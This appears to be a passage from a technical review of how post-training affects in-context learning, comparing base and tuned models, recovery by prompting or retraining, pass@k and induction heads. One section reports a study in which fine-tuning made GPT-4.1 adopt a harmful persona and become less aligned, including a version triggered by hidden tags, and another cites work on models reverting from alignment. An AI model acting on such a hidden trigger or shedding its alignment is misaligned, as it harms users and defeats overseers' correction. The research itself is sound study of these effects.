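Format probably doesn't explain the decline, because the researchers used the training data's template throughout. Sharpening alone wouldn't make a model switch from the prompt's answer to a remembered one. The results fit a growing prior in favour of remembered facts, but each question had only one contradictory passage, so they don't show whether more evidence would overcome that prior. The decline also occurred during SFT alone, so preference fine-tuning need not be the cause when a released chat model gives a remembered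 fact instead of the prompt's answer.

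## Experiments that fine-tune a model and try to recover what it lost

Comparing released models can show a difference without showing its cause. To get closer to the cause, researchers can fine-tune a model themselves. They measure its behaviour, change one part of its training, such as the data or the objective, and measure the behaviour again. If a behaviour has disappeared, they try to restore it with examples in the prompt or brief retraining.

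If examples in the prompt restore the behaviour, the tuned model was still able to produce it, because the examples do not change the weights. Retraining does change them, so the model may have learned the behaviour a second time. Recovery by retraining is therefore most informative when it is much faster than the original learning.

### A law for the learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how quickly a Bayesian learner's predictions improve as it sees more examples. Suppose the examples could come from the correct task or from a rival. After $n$ examples of the correct task, the probability the learner gives to the next one is

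$$p(n)=\frac{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn}+\rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn}}.$$

The priors of the correct task and its rival are $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$. An example has probability $P_+$ under the correct task and $P_-$ under the rival, so $P_+$ represents how well the model knows the correct task. The learning efficiency $K$ is the number of Bayesian updates that one example counts as. The formula treats every example as equally informative.

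With equal priors, $P_+=0.8$, $P_-=0.2$ and $K=1$, the law gives the two-coin forecasts after a run of heads. Lowering $\rho_+$ to 0.001 produces the late learner from the changed-prior example, and lowering $K$ to 0.5 produces the slow learner. Lowering $P_+$ lowers the ceiling. The law has no term for forgetting, so fitting it could make a forgetful learner, which also has a low ceiling, look like one with poorer knowledge of the task.

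The two tasks become equally probable after

$$n=\frac{\ln(\rho_-/\rho_+)}{K\,\ln(P_+/P_-)}$$

examples. For the coins, each tenfold cut in a small prior adds only 1.7 heads, whereas halving $K$ doubles the total.

### Supervised training and DPO on artificial documents

Arora and colleagues tested the law by training GPT-2-style networks on Xie and colleagues' synthetic documents, which come from five hidden Markov models. Networks with at least three layers learned in context. The fitted priors were roughly equal for the five tasks, as they were in the training data, which is some evidence that this term does measure a prior. Longer examples also gave a higher $K$, as expected if they carry more information.

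The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on text from only one of the five tasks. Light supervised training strongly changed the priors but left the networks' knowledge of each task mostly intact. Past a certain amount of training, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured task, and larger networks needed more training to reach that point. Heavier training also reduced their knowledge of the other four tasks.

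For DPO, the preferred text came from the favoured task and the rejected text from one of the others. This training lowered the probability of correct examples under every task, including the favoured one, as DPO's loss allows. DPO therefore changed more than just the prior in this experiment.

This is weaker evidence about preference fine-tuning in general. The law fitted less well as DPO continued, so its estimates of task knowledge became less reliable just as they began to show damage. The preferences were also unusual, because every pair followed the same empty prompt and the preferred text always came from the same source. Human labellers usually compare two answers to a particular request.

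### A lower prior in a released model

Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with three others that contain no priors or tasks. On the synthetic networks before fine-tuning, all four fitted about equally well, with typical errors just under 3% of the average probability. The Bayesian law did best when the researchers fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the next best. On seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

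They also fitted the law to the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Instruct version had a lower prior for behaviours that post-training discourages, but enough examples could still bring those behaviours back. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changed the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them.

The recovery is good evidence that the tuned model could still produce the behaviour, whether or not the law holds. Attributing the change to the prior does depend on the law, and curves without a prior fitted about as well. The base model could already produce these behaviours, so the result is mostly evidence about task recognition. It also reflects the combined effect of all the stages of Llama's post-training.

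### Changing the data or the reward

In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the data and the objective independently to separate two possible causes of such changes. Each sequence pairs positions from 1 to 16 with labels of 0 or 1. Under a threshold rule, every position from some point upwards is labelled 1. Under an interval rule, the 1s stop again at a higher position. Labels flip at random 8% of the time, so a few 0s at high positions might be noise, an exception at one position or the first sign of an interval.

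Interval rules made up a quarter of the original training sequences, and small transformers trained on these sequences predicted almost as well as the ideal Bayesian predictor. Other networks, trained with interval rules in 2% of the sequences or in none, made predictions that closely matched those of ideal predictors with these smaller priors on interval rules. Researchers can therefore recognise a changed prior when fine-tuning produces one.

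The researchers trained the original networks for another 20,000 steps under four conditions. The data either kept the interval rules or left them out, and the objective was either the usual log loss or a reward equal to the probability the network gave the correct label.

Leaving out the interval rules cut their implied prior from 0.25 to $10^{-7.4}$, which lowered the odds by a factor of about eight million. The networks then recognised an interval rule about seven observations later than an ideal predictor with the original prior, but no later than one with the new prior. This is an unusually clear example of networks that learn late because their prior has changed, while still updating correctly on evidence.

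The reward had a different effect. Suppose the next label is 1 with probability 0.6, and the network gives it probability $q$. Its expected reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$, whereas log loss is lowest at $q=0.6$. Training on the reward therefore pushed predictions to extremes. It multiplied their log-odds by eight to ten, enough to turn a forecast of 60% into one of 96% to 98%. The prior stayed where it was, and so did the response to evidence once the researchers had corrected for the sharpening.

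To test recovery, Li and colleagues returned the networks trained without interval rules to the original data and log loss. The prior, the response to evidence and the timing of that response recovered within 200 to 600 steps, at most 3% of the time spent removing them. The speed suggests that the networks had kept much of what they needed for these behaviors, and probes of their hidden states support this. But the retraining data contained interval rules, so the networks may have relearned part of the ability. To measure how much they relearned, one could time the same training on a network that had never seen an interval rule.

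The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo 3 Base and Llama 3.1 Base by training small sets of added weights for 512 steps. The reward again sharpened predictions about tenfold. Leaving out interval rules only halved the prior on those rules, from 0.35 to 0.17 in one model and 0.16 in the other. Both models also responded to evidence for an interval more weakly than their new priors implied, so the change in prior doesn't fully explain their behaviour. The researchers ran each condition only once.

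Neither objective used human preferences, so these experiments can't show what preference data do to a model.

### The preference stage in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3

The developers of the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so researchers can compare the stages directly. OLMo 3 has two post-trained versions, Instruct and Think, and Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1 Base. All three models went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Li and colleagues gave each checkpoint their sequences as text and measured how well it predicted the labels.

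| Change during DPO | OLMo 3 Instruct | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess log loss on threshold rules | +0.035 | +0.12 |
| Accuracy at new positions far from the threshold | −7 points | −12 points |
| Delay in moving towards an interval rule | 1.8 observations | 2.2 observations |

This is some of the most direct evidence that preference fine-tuning can make in-context prediction worse, because it isolates the DPO stage. In OLMo 3 Think, however, similar changes appeared during SFT, and DPO then changed nothing. RLVR didn't affect these measures in any of the three. Two developers can also get very different results from the same base model. Llama 3.1 Instruct differed from its base in only five small ways on these tests, while Tülu 3 differed from Llama 3.1 Instruct in 29.

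The controlled experiments do not explain the damage from DPO. Training without interval rules reproduced none of the three changes in the table. Training with the reward reproduced the fall in accuracy but not the delay, and it raised the log loss 26 to 58 times as much as DPO did.

In the same tests, none of the 14 checkpoints, not even the base models, behaved like an ideal learner that gives interval rules any prior probability. When the labels at three positions pointed to an interval, the models' predictions shifted 9% to 43% as much as the ideal predictor's. Even a prior of 0.5% would have produced more than 80% of the ideal predictor's shift. The models' predictions also changed at positions where an interval rule would make no difference. With example sequences in the prompt, the models seemed to copy the labels of nearby positions. Without examples, most seemed to adjust their estimate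 of how common each label was.

No stage of post-training changed this pattern. The base models showed no sign of a procedure for learning interval rules on this task, so post-training could hardly have removed one. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and had to predict labels without reasoning, so larger models or models allowed to give longer answers might do better.

### Habits and new evidence

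Reinforcement learning could make a model slower to abandon a familiar rule, because familiar actions earn most of the rewards, or quicker, because changing course at the right moment also earns rewards. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this with small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles.

In one type of puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time and otherwise fails by bad luck. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so that the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, always does. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

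$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2^k}.$$

If the agent has one attempt left, the hammer works with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$. So the hammer is the better choice when $\pi$ exceeds 0.44.

| Failures so far | Probability that the lock has changed | Model's share on the hammer before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

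Before reinforcement learning, the models' probabilities for the tools matched the ideal belief almost exactly, because the player in their training games had chosen tools in proportion to that belief. Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to choose the key after one failure, when it was still the better choice, and less likely to choose it after two, when it no longer was. The models earned more, but their probabilities no longer matched the ideal belief, much as Li and colleagues' reward produced overconfident forecasts.

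This improvement depended on how often players switched tools in time in the original training games. When they did so in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning made these runs worse, cutting the hammer's small remaining probability by between a quarter and a half.

The reason is that the algorithm has the model make several attempts at the same puzzle and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that group. A run had about an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that won by switching was 35. Making the groups larger doesn't help if the total number of attempts stays the same. At 256 attempts per group, a run covered only 400 puzzles, and if 5% of those had changed locks, at most about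 20 groups could include such a win. Only one run in ten learned to switch, compared with all ten when each puzzle came up eight times.

The loss was also reversible. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. In another test, 21 of 30 runs that had failed to learn succeeded with continued training alone. A tuned model that doesn't respond to new evidence may therefore have encountered too few cases in which the alternative succeeded.

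The reward in these experiments was success in a game, and the main runs had no KL penalty. If preference training works similarly, its effect on in-context learning will depend on whether labellers favour answers that follow unusual evidence in the prompt, and on whether the model ever produces such answers for them to judge.

### Cases of incomplete recovery

Fine-tuning can also damage the learning procedure itself. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) prove this in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* for a single layer of linear attention pretrained to solve regression problems from examples. Fine-tuning then trains the layer to solve one particular problem with no examples in the prompt. If all the layer's weights can change, the best weights for this task make examples useless. Even with unlimited examples in the prompt, the layer's error is as large as if it always answered zero.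 This holds both for the problem it was fine-tuned on and for the one with the opposite coefficients.

The damage nearly disappears if fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, excluding unavoidable noise, a layer with 20 input variables has an error of $1/576$ on both problems when given unlimited examples. Its error without examples falls to $1/12$. Adding few-shot prompts for the fine-tuning problem to the training data removes the remaining few-shot error on that problem but raises it from $1/576$ to $4/576$ on the opposite one.

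The proof supports a narrow version of Branwen's argument by showing that training on prompts without examples can destroy a model's ability to use examples. But it describes an extreme case, in which a tiny model reaches the exact optimum for one task. Ordinary preference fine-tuning covers many tasks and usually stops well short of any optimum.

For full-sized models, *Predicting vs. Acting* reports that further training did not fully undo the effects of RLHF on next-token prediction. The paper compares how well Llama 2 and OLMo base models and their RLHF-tuned versions predict nine collections of text. The tuned models were worse on all nine, including conversations with chat assistants, and they remained worse after both kinds of model were trained further on similar text.

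Overconfidence alone can't explain the difference. In a separate test on the last words of stories, the researchers counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to 10.0 in its chat version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion-parameter pair. Overconfidence that only sharpens the distribution would leave the ranking unchanged, so RLHF or another stage of post-training must have changed the ranking itself.

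The retraining result is weak evidence of permanent loss. The paper claims only that recovery is "not *trivial*" and leaves open whether the ability remained in the weights. A longer run might have closed the gap, especially since the researchers gave the base models the same extra training, so the tuned models had to catch up with models that were still being trained. The test also used ordinary text, which requires much knowledge but seldom requires learning a new rule from examples. Sorensen and colleagues had more success retraining post-trained models directly on few-shot tasks.

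In a forum post from the Winter 2026 round of the MATS research programme, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe testing whether prompting could restore behaviour that a model had lost in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless questions and answers about the life of a notorious historical figure. The model began to identify as that person, and its answers to unrelated questions became less aligned with ordinary values. The researchers then filled the prompt with answers typical of an AI assistant.

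| Passes through the fine-tuning data | Answers that identify as the figure, before correction | Share of the alignment loss that examples recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 14% |

Berczi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and examples both shift the same log-odds, so longer fine-tuning produces a prior that the examples can no longer overcome. If so, more examples should eventually work. Going from 71% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 40, which a limited number of extra examples should offset. But the true odds could be much higher than 99 to 1, because the 99% rate comes from only about a hundred answers. If recovery levelled off with more examples, that would instead suggest that fine-tuning had changed the model's procedure or given it a fixed style of answer.

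The form of the examples also mattered. In the earliest versions of the model, four or eight correcting examples made the persona more common, perhaps because their question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data. The researchers also trained a version that adopted the persona only when a prompt contained certain tags. Correcting examples with the tags reduced the persona's rate from 60% to zero, while the same kind of examples without the tags raised it to 72%. Testing only untagged examples would have wrongly suggested that prompting could not restore the original behaviour. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on a model that had already been post-trained, so the results are only weak evidence about preference tuning.

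### Recovery as a test of capability

Failure to recover a behaviour may only mean that the budget was too small. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three effects that post-training can have on information the reward ignores: the network may lose it, keep it but stop using it in decisions, or keep using it while devoting less of its activity to it. In small networks, most post-training left the information in place. SFT usually stopped it from affecting decisions, while DPO and reinforcement learning with a sufficient KL penalty preserved its influence on choices between equally rewarded answers. The networks lost the information only after very long training with strong weight decay.

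The researchers then froze these networks and trained a new output layer on a task that needed the ignored information. The less activity that still carried the information, the longer this training took. After that activity had fallen two-hundredfold, the network was no easier to retrain than an untrained one, even though almost all the information was still there. Someone relying on a short retraining test would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

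A successful recovery can also mislead, because further training tends to move a tuned model back towards its base model whatever the new data contain. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and report that it is stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a similar pattern when models were learning new facts. The more a skill had improved in post-training, the more it declined afterwards, with a correlation of about 0.9. If retraining on few-shot prompts restores in-context learning, researchers should therefore check whether the same amount of training on unrelated text would also restore it.

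Relearning speed can also show whether a model has kept something from earlier training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that after later training had reversed a fine-tuned behaviour, models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. The earlier training had left a trace in the weights even though the behaviour had faded from the outputs. A model with such a trace may regain a skill after a few hundred training steps even if no prompt could elicit it beforehand, so it counts as having the capability only if the test allows retraining.

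## How much of a tuned model's behaviour a base model can produce

Recovery experiments start from a tuned model and look for what it lost. Other experiments try to make a base model behave like its tuned version without changing its weights. If a prompt is enough, post-training mainly made existing abilities easier to elicit, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds. If prompting fails, post-training may have added something, or the prompt may have been a poor one.

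### Three example answers in place of training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how often a base model and its tuned version disagree. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The large disagreements were more common early in an answer and mostly involved words that set the tone or structure, such as "However" and "Thank", or words that begin a refusal.

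These figures understate how differently the two models write on their own, because the chat model wrote all the preceding text and the base model never had to open an answer well or stay on topic. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have chosen a different token at about 45 positions, and each choice could have changed everything after it. Even a word that may seem purely stylistic, such as "sorry", can determine whether the user gets an answer.

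Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that contains general instructions and three questions with example answers. The example answers have a friendly opening, an organised list of details where appropriate, and a short summary. One declines a request for ways to torture a friend and offers constructive advice instead. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers that base models produced with this prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety.

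| Base model | Average score without examples | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Three examples closed most of the gap for the smallest Llama model, and the other two base models outscored their tuned versions. This is good evidence that base models can adopt an assistant's manner from a prompt, but weaker evidence about harder skills, because the ratings partly reflect the polished format that the examples demonstrate. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still require tuning.

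### Follow-up questions and longer prompts

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, comparing nine base models prompted with URIAL to their tuned versions on MT-Bench. MT-Bench asks a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. The tuned model had the higher average and second-turn scores in all nine pairs, and the higher first-turn score in seven. The two exceptions, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, were both in Lin and colleagues' original study. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the released GPT-4.

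Part of the second-turn failure came from the prompt, whose examples all ended after one exchange. Extending them to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Leaving the original examples unchanged and adding three new two-turn ones instead raised it to 6.71. The base model was clearly more capable than its score with the original prompt suggested, but the tuned version still scored a full point higher, at 7.73.

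First-turn scores levelled off after 10 to 30 single-turn examples, although Llama 3.1 8B had room for more than 200. A search for the most useful extra examples brought its first-turn score to 7.81, against 8.27 for the tuned version, but the search used the benchmark's own scores to choose them. The plateau would make sense if the model had already recognised what kind of answer to give, because more examples of the same kind would then do little to improve how well it answers.

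The settings for choosing tokens mattered almost as much as the examples. When the base Mistral 7B always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored about 6.5 on the first turn with no examples and 7.0 with URIAL. At higher temperatures it did much worse, while the tuned model hardly changed. So base models seem less capable than they are partly because they tend to sample bad continuations.

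Zhao and colleagues also paired each example question with the answer to a different one. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 6.95 to 5.69 with three examples, and from 7.81 to 2.13 with six. Min and colleagues' random labels lowered performance far less, but they contained no alternative rule for the model to follow. The mismatched answers imply that an answer need not address its question, and the base model seems to have followed that rule more closely when given more examples. If so, it was using the examples for more than their style.

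The researchers also used the same examples for supervised fine-tuning. With up to 50 examples, prompting and fine-tuning gave Mistral 7B almost the same first-turn score. Although all the examples had a single turn, fine-tuning on more of them generalised to the second turn and improved the score there, while adding more to the prompt lowered it.

### Reproducing a particular answer

A base model could earn high ratings with answers quite unlike those of its tuned version. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, therefore compared the wording of the answers. They reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems and computed the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ as

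$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two answers each have 100 distinct stems and share 50, their overlap is $50/150$, or 0.33. Two answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to the same question had an average overlap of 0.34 on open-ended questions and 0.36 on disputed ones. With the best prompt, the base model's average overlap with the chat model was 0.33 and 0.31, respectively. By this measure, the base model's answers were about as close to the chat model's as the chat model's were to each other.

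That prompt included three example answers from the chat model and a summary of the chat model's answer to the very question being asked. The base model's figure also uses only the closest of its five answers, while the chat model's figures are averages over all pairs. So the base model could write up given content in the chat model's style, but the result doesn't show that it would have chosen that content without the summary.

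The same study offers a less worrying interpretation of tuned models' narrow outputs. On disputed questions, the base model usually argued for one side, which varied between samples, while the chat model usually presented both sides in one answer. When a base-model answer contained information that the chat model left out, GPT-4 tended to rate it as unhelpful. Tuning therefore reduced the variety between answers but made each one cover more. This works for open-ended advice but doesn't help with tasks that test in-context steerability, where the model has to predict one particular person's answer.

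### Steering vectors on a frozen model

The blog post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes a stronger method. Its author left the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trained a vector $v_\ell$ for each of its 36 layers, which the model adds to that layer's activations:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v_\ell.$$

The vectors contained about 92,000 numbers in total. A better version used three vectors per layer, or 276,000 numbers. Gradient descent adjusted the vectors to predict conversations from Tülu 3's SFT data, with 100 to 20,000 conversations per run.

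With the best vectors, the model came close to the official tuned version on 25 short tasks graded by Claude Haiku 4.5. It followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. It had the most trouble ending its turn. In one of the better runs, it typically got through six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages too.

Training vectors is a stronger intervention than prompting. A prompt can produce only the activations that the network computes from some text, while a vector can push them anywhere, including into states that no text would produce. Gradient descent also tunes every number in the vectors using up to thousands of conversations, whereas a person writing a prompt tries a few wordings. Adding a fixed vector to a layer is the same as changing a bias, one of the constants that a layer can add to its output. Whether the model is "frozen" therefore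 depends partly on whether the vectors count as parameters, and the method is closer to a very small fine-tuning run than to a prompt.

The vectors amount to about 0.007% of the model's parameters and are the same for every request, so they can't have supplied much of the knowledge in the answers. According to the post, the base model may already have known what conversations with assistants look like, which is plausible for a recent model trained on web text. But the test was short and informal, and the vectors were trained on demonstrations, so it provides little evidence about what preference data add.

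### Whether the same tasks stay hard

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested whether a base model with examples in its prompt and a tuned model without them succeed on the same tasks. They used versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with up to 13 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned themselves on 37 tasks phrased as instructions. Across the test tasks, the base models' few-shot scores had a statistically significant rank correlation with the tuned models' scores.

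A high rank correlation shows that the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both models, but the models may not be equally capable. If a base model scores 30, 50 and 70 on three tasks and the tuned model scores 60, 80 and 100, the correlation is perfect although the tuned model is 30 points better on each. The correlation may also arise partly because some tasks are harder for any model, whatever its training.

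Results on six unfamiliar tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, are more direct evidence. Given examples, the base models could solve every task that the tuned models solved. Tuning brought larger gains on tasks closer to the training data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limit what a tuned model can do, with some influence from the tuning data. Their experiments support this for one kind of supervised training on fairly small models. They included no preference training or reinforcement learning, so they can't establish a limit for post-training in general.

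### Counting several attempts

All these comparisons depend on how many attempts each model gets. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In practice, researchers draw $n \ge k$ answers and count the $c$ correct ones. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ of these answers that contain at least one correct answer, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

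Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. A tuned model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Their average scores are as follows:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The tuned model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but the base model can solve more of the test if someone can pick out the correct answer from a hundred attempts. Researchers call it sharpening when tuning raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k flat or lower at large $k$.

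### Reinforcement learning and the range of solvable problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossover in models trained with RLVR. It compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models on mathematics with versions trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar on coding and visual problems, although the starting models there had already had some tuning.

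With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. The researchers therefore checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Of the 25 such problems that the base model answered correctly at least once, 24 had at least one sound chain of reasoning. The figure for the trained model was 23 out of 25. A guessed computer program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

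In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Raising the temperature until the trained model's outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the difference, so the loss of variety doesn't fully explain it. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Distillation, in which the model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, raised pass@$k$ at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods draw on reasoning already present in the base model, while distillation can add to it.

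In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) got a different result by applying RLVR to checkpoints from many points in the pretraining of their own one-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning directly from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same problems during SFT, so it had less need to explore.

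The order of training can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also had no SFT before reinforcement learning. The difference may come from the number of attempts, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 and many of the earlier crossovers needed more than that. Their base model was also much weaker, which left more room for improvement. Training raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18% at the earliest checkpoint where it worked.

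After enough pretraining, both routes ended at about the same level, because SFT itself raised pass@32 substantially. The gains from reinforcement learning depended heavily on pretraining. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective than SFT until pretraining included more mathematical text. That extra text increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the model's size did.

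RLVR results are only indirect evidence about preference training. Both RLVR and RLHF reward answers that the model generates, so RLHF may also strengthen common answers at the expense of rare ones. But a preference reward reflects style and helpfulness as well as correctness, and most requests to a chat assistant have no single right answer, so pass@k is hard to apply to them. DPO may differ more from RLVR because its preferred answers can come from another model, as in distillation, which did widen the range of problems that models could solve.

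### Base and instruct models on mathematics

Instruct models allow a comparison closer to ordinary post-training, though their training still combines several stages. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) evaluated base and instruct models with 0.6 billion to one trillion parameters, giving each 20 attempts. On GSM8K without examples in the prompt, base models did much better. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 91% of the problems, and the instruct version solved about 58%. With eight examples, the scores were 95% and 92%, so the instruct model could still solve most of the problems it had missed without them.

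The size of the gap without examples is hard to interpret because the base and instruct models used different sampling methods. The base models started each attempt with a different one of their most probable first tokens, then always chose the most probable next token. The instruct models sampled repeatedly. The first method guarantees 20 different openings, while repeated sampling may produce nearly the same answer 20 times if the model gives that answer most of the probability. Munjal and colleagues left it to future work to test the instruct models with the first method.

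The results also depended on the grading program. On another mathematics benchmark, the Qwen3 14B base model led its instruct version by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another. On a test of medical calculations, base models scored higher in six of eight comparisons, but two base models from different developers had identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests an error in the table. Tuning clearly helped some small models. For example, a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters rose from 29% to 67% on competition mathematics. The study is therefore stronger evidence that rankings depend on the testing method than that base models reason better.

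### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

Lv and colleagues' definition counts any probability above zero as an ability. Under that definition, a program that picks tokens at random would be as capable as any base model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a program writes any given 20-token solution with probability $10^{-100}$. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the base models' success within around 128 to 1,024 attempts.

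*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes asking whether a model produces complete solutions often enough to find them within a feasible budget. The answer depends on the prompt, the sampling method and the number of attempts, and failure never proves that the probability of success is zero. If a model fails all 64 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at the 95% confidence level.

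Qu's experiment shows why small probabilities matter for training. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. The first operation moves the first digit to the end, and the second adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models carried out each operation almost perfectly separately, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, with 64 attempts at each.

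Reinforcement learning then left two of the models at zero and raised the third, Gemma 3 1B, to an average of 48%. Before this training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reward. The other two models knew both operations, but that was not enough for reinforcement learning to work. After supervised training on 100 combined examples, one of them solved 6% of the test problems per attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. Calling all three models "already capable" before training would hide the difference that determined which of them could learn.

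Pass@k can also be misleading in tests of in-context learning, where there may be only two possible answers. On a flipped-label prompt, a model that guesses at random has a 99.9% chance of giving the flipped label at least once in ten attempts. A better test counts an attempt as successful only if the model labels a whole set of new inputs correctly. With 20 inputs, random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts, so a success within a hundred attempts would be good evidence that the model had picked up the rule from its prompt.

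## Evidence from inside the network

Testing a tuned model's outputs can't always show whether it has lost the mechanisms for learning from its prompt or still has them but uses them less. Some researchers therefore look for the parts of the network that do this learning. They mostly study attention heads, which are the attention operations that run in parallel within each layer of a transformer, each with its own weights. Researchers can read a head's output, copy it into another run of the model, or disable the head and see which abilities suffer.

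### Induction heads

Suppose that token A appeared earlier in a prompt, followed by B, and that A has just appeared again. An induction head makes B more likely to come next. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain, this takes two heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The position that holds B now also holds a record that A came before it.
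2. At the second A, the induction head attends to positions with a record of A before them. This leads it to B, and it raises B's probability.

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the two heads together make "sat" more likely, then "on", and so on. One-layer networks don't form this circuit because the second step needs the output of the first.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is a very simple learning procedure. Olsson and colleagues suggested that looser versions, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning in large models. In the 34 transformers they examined, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning sharply improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling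 the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger models. Disabling all the induction heads while the models read artificial token sequences reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads therefore seem essential for learning at least some patterns of arbitrary tokens.

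### Function vectors

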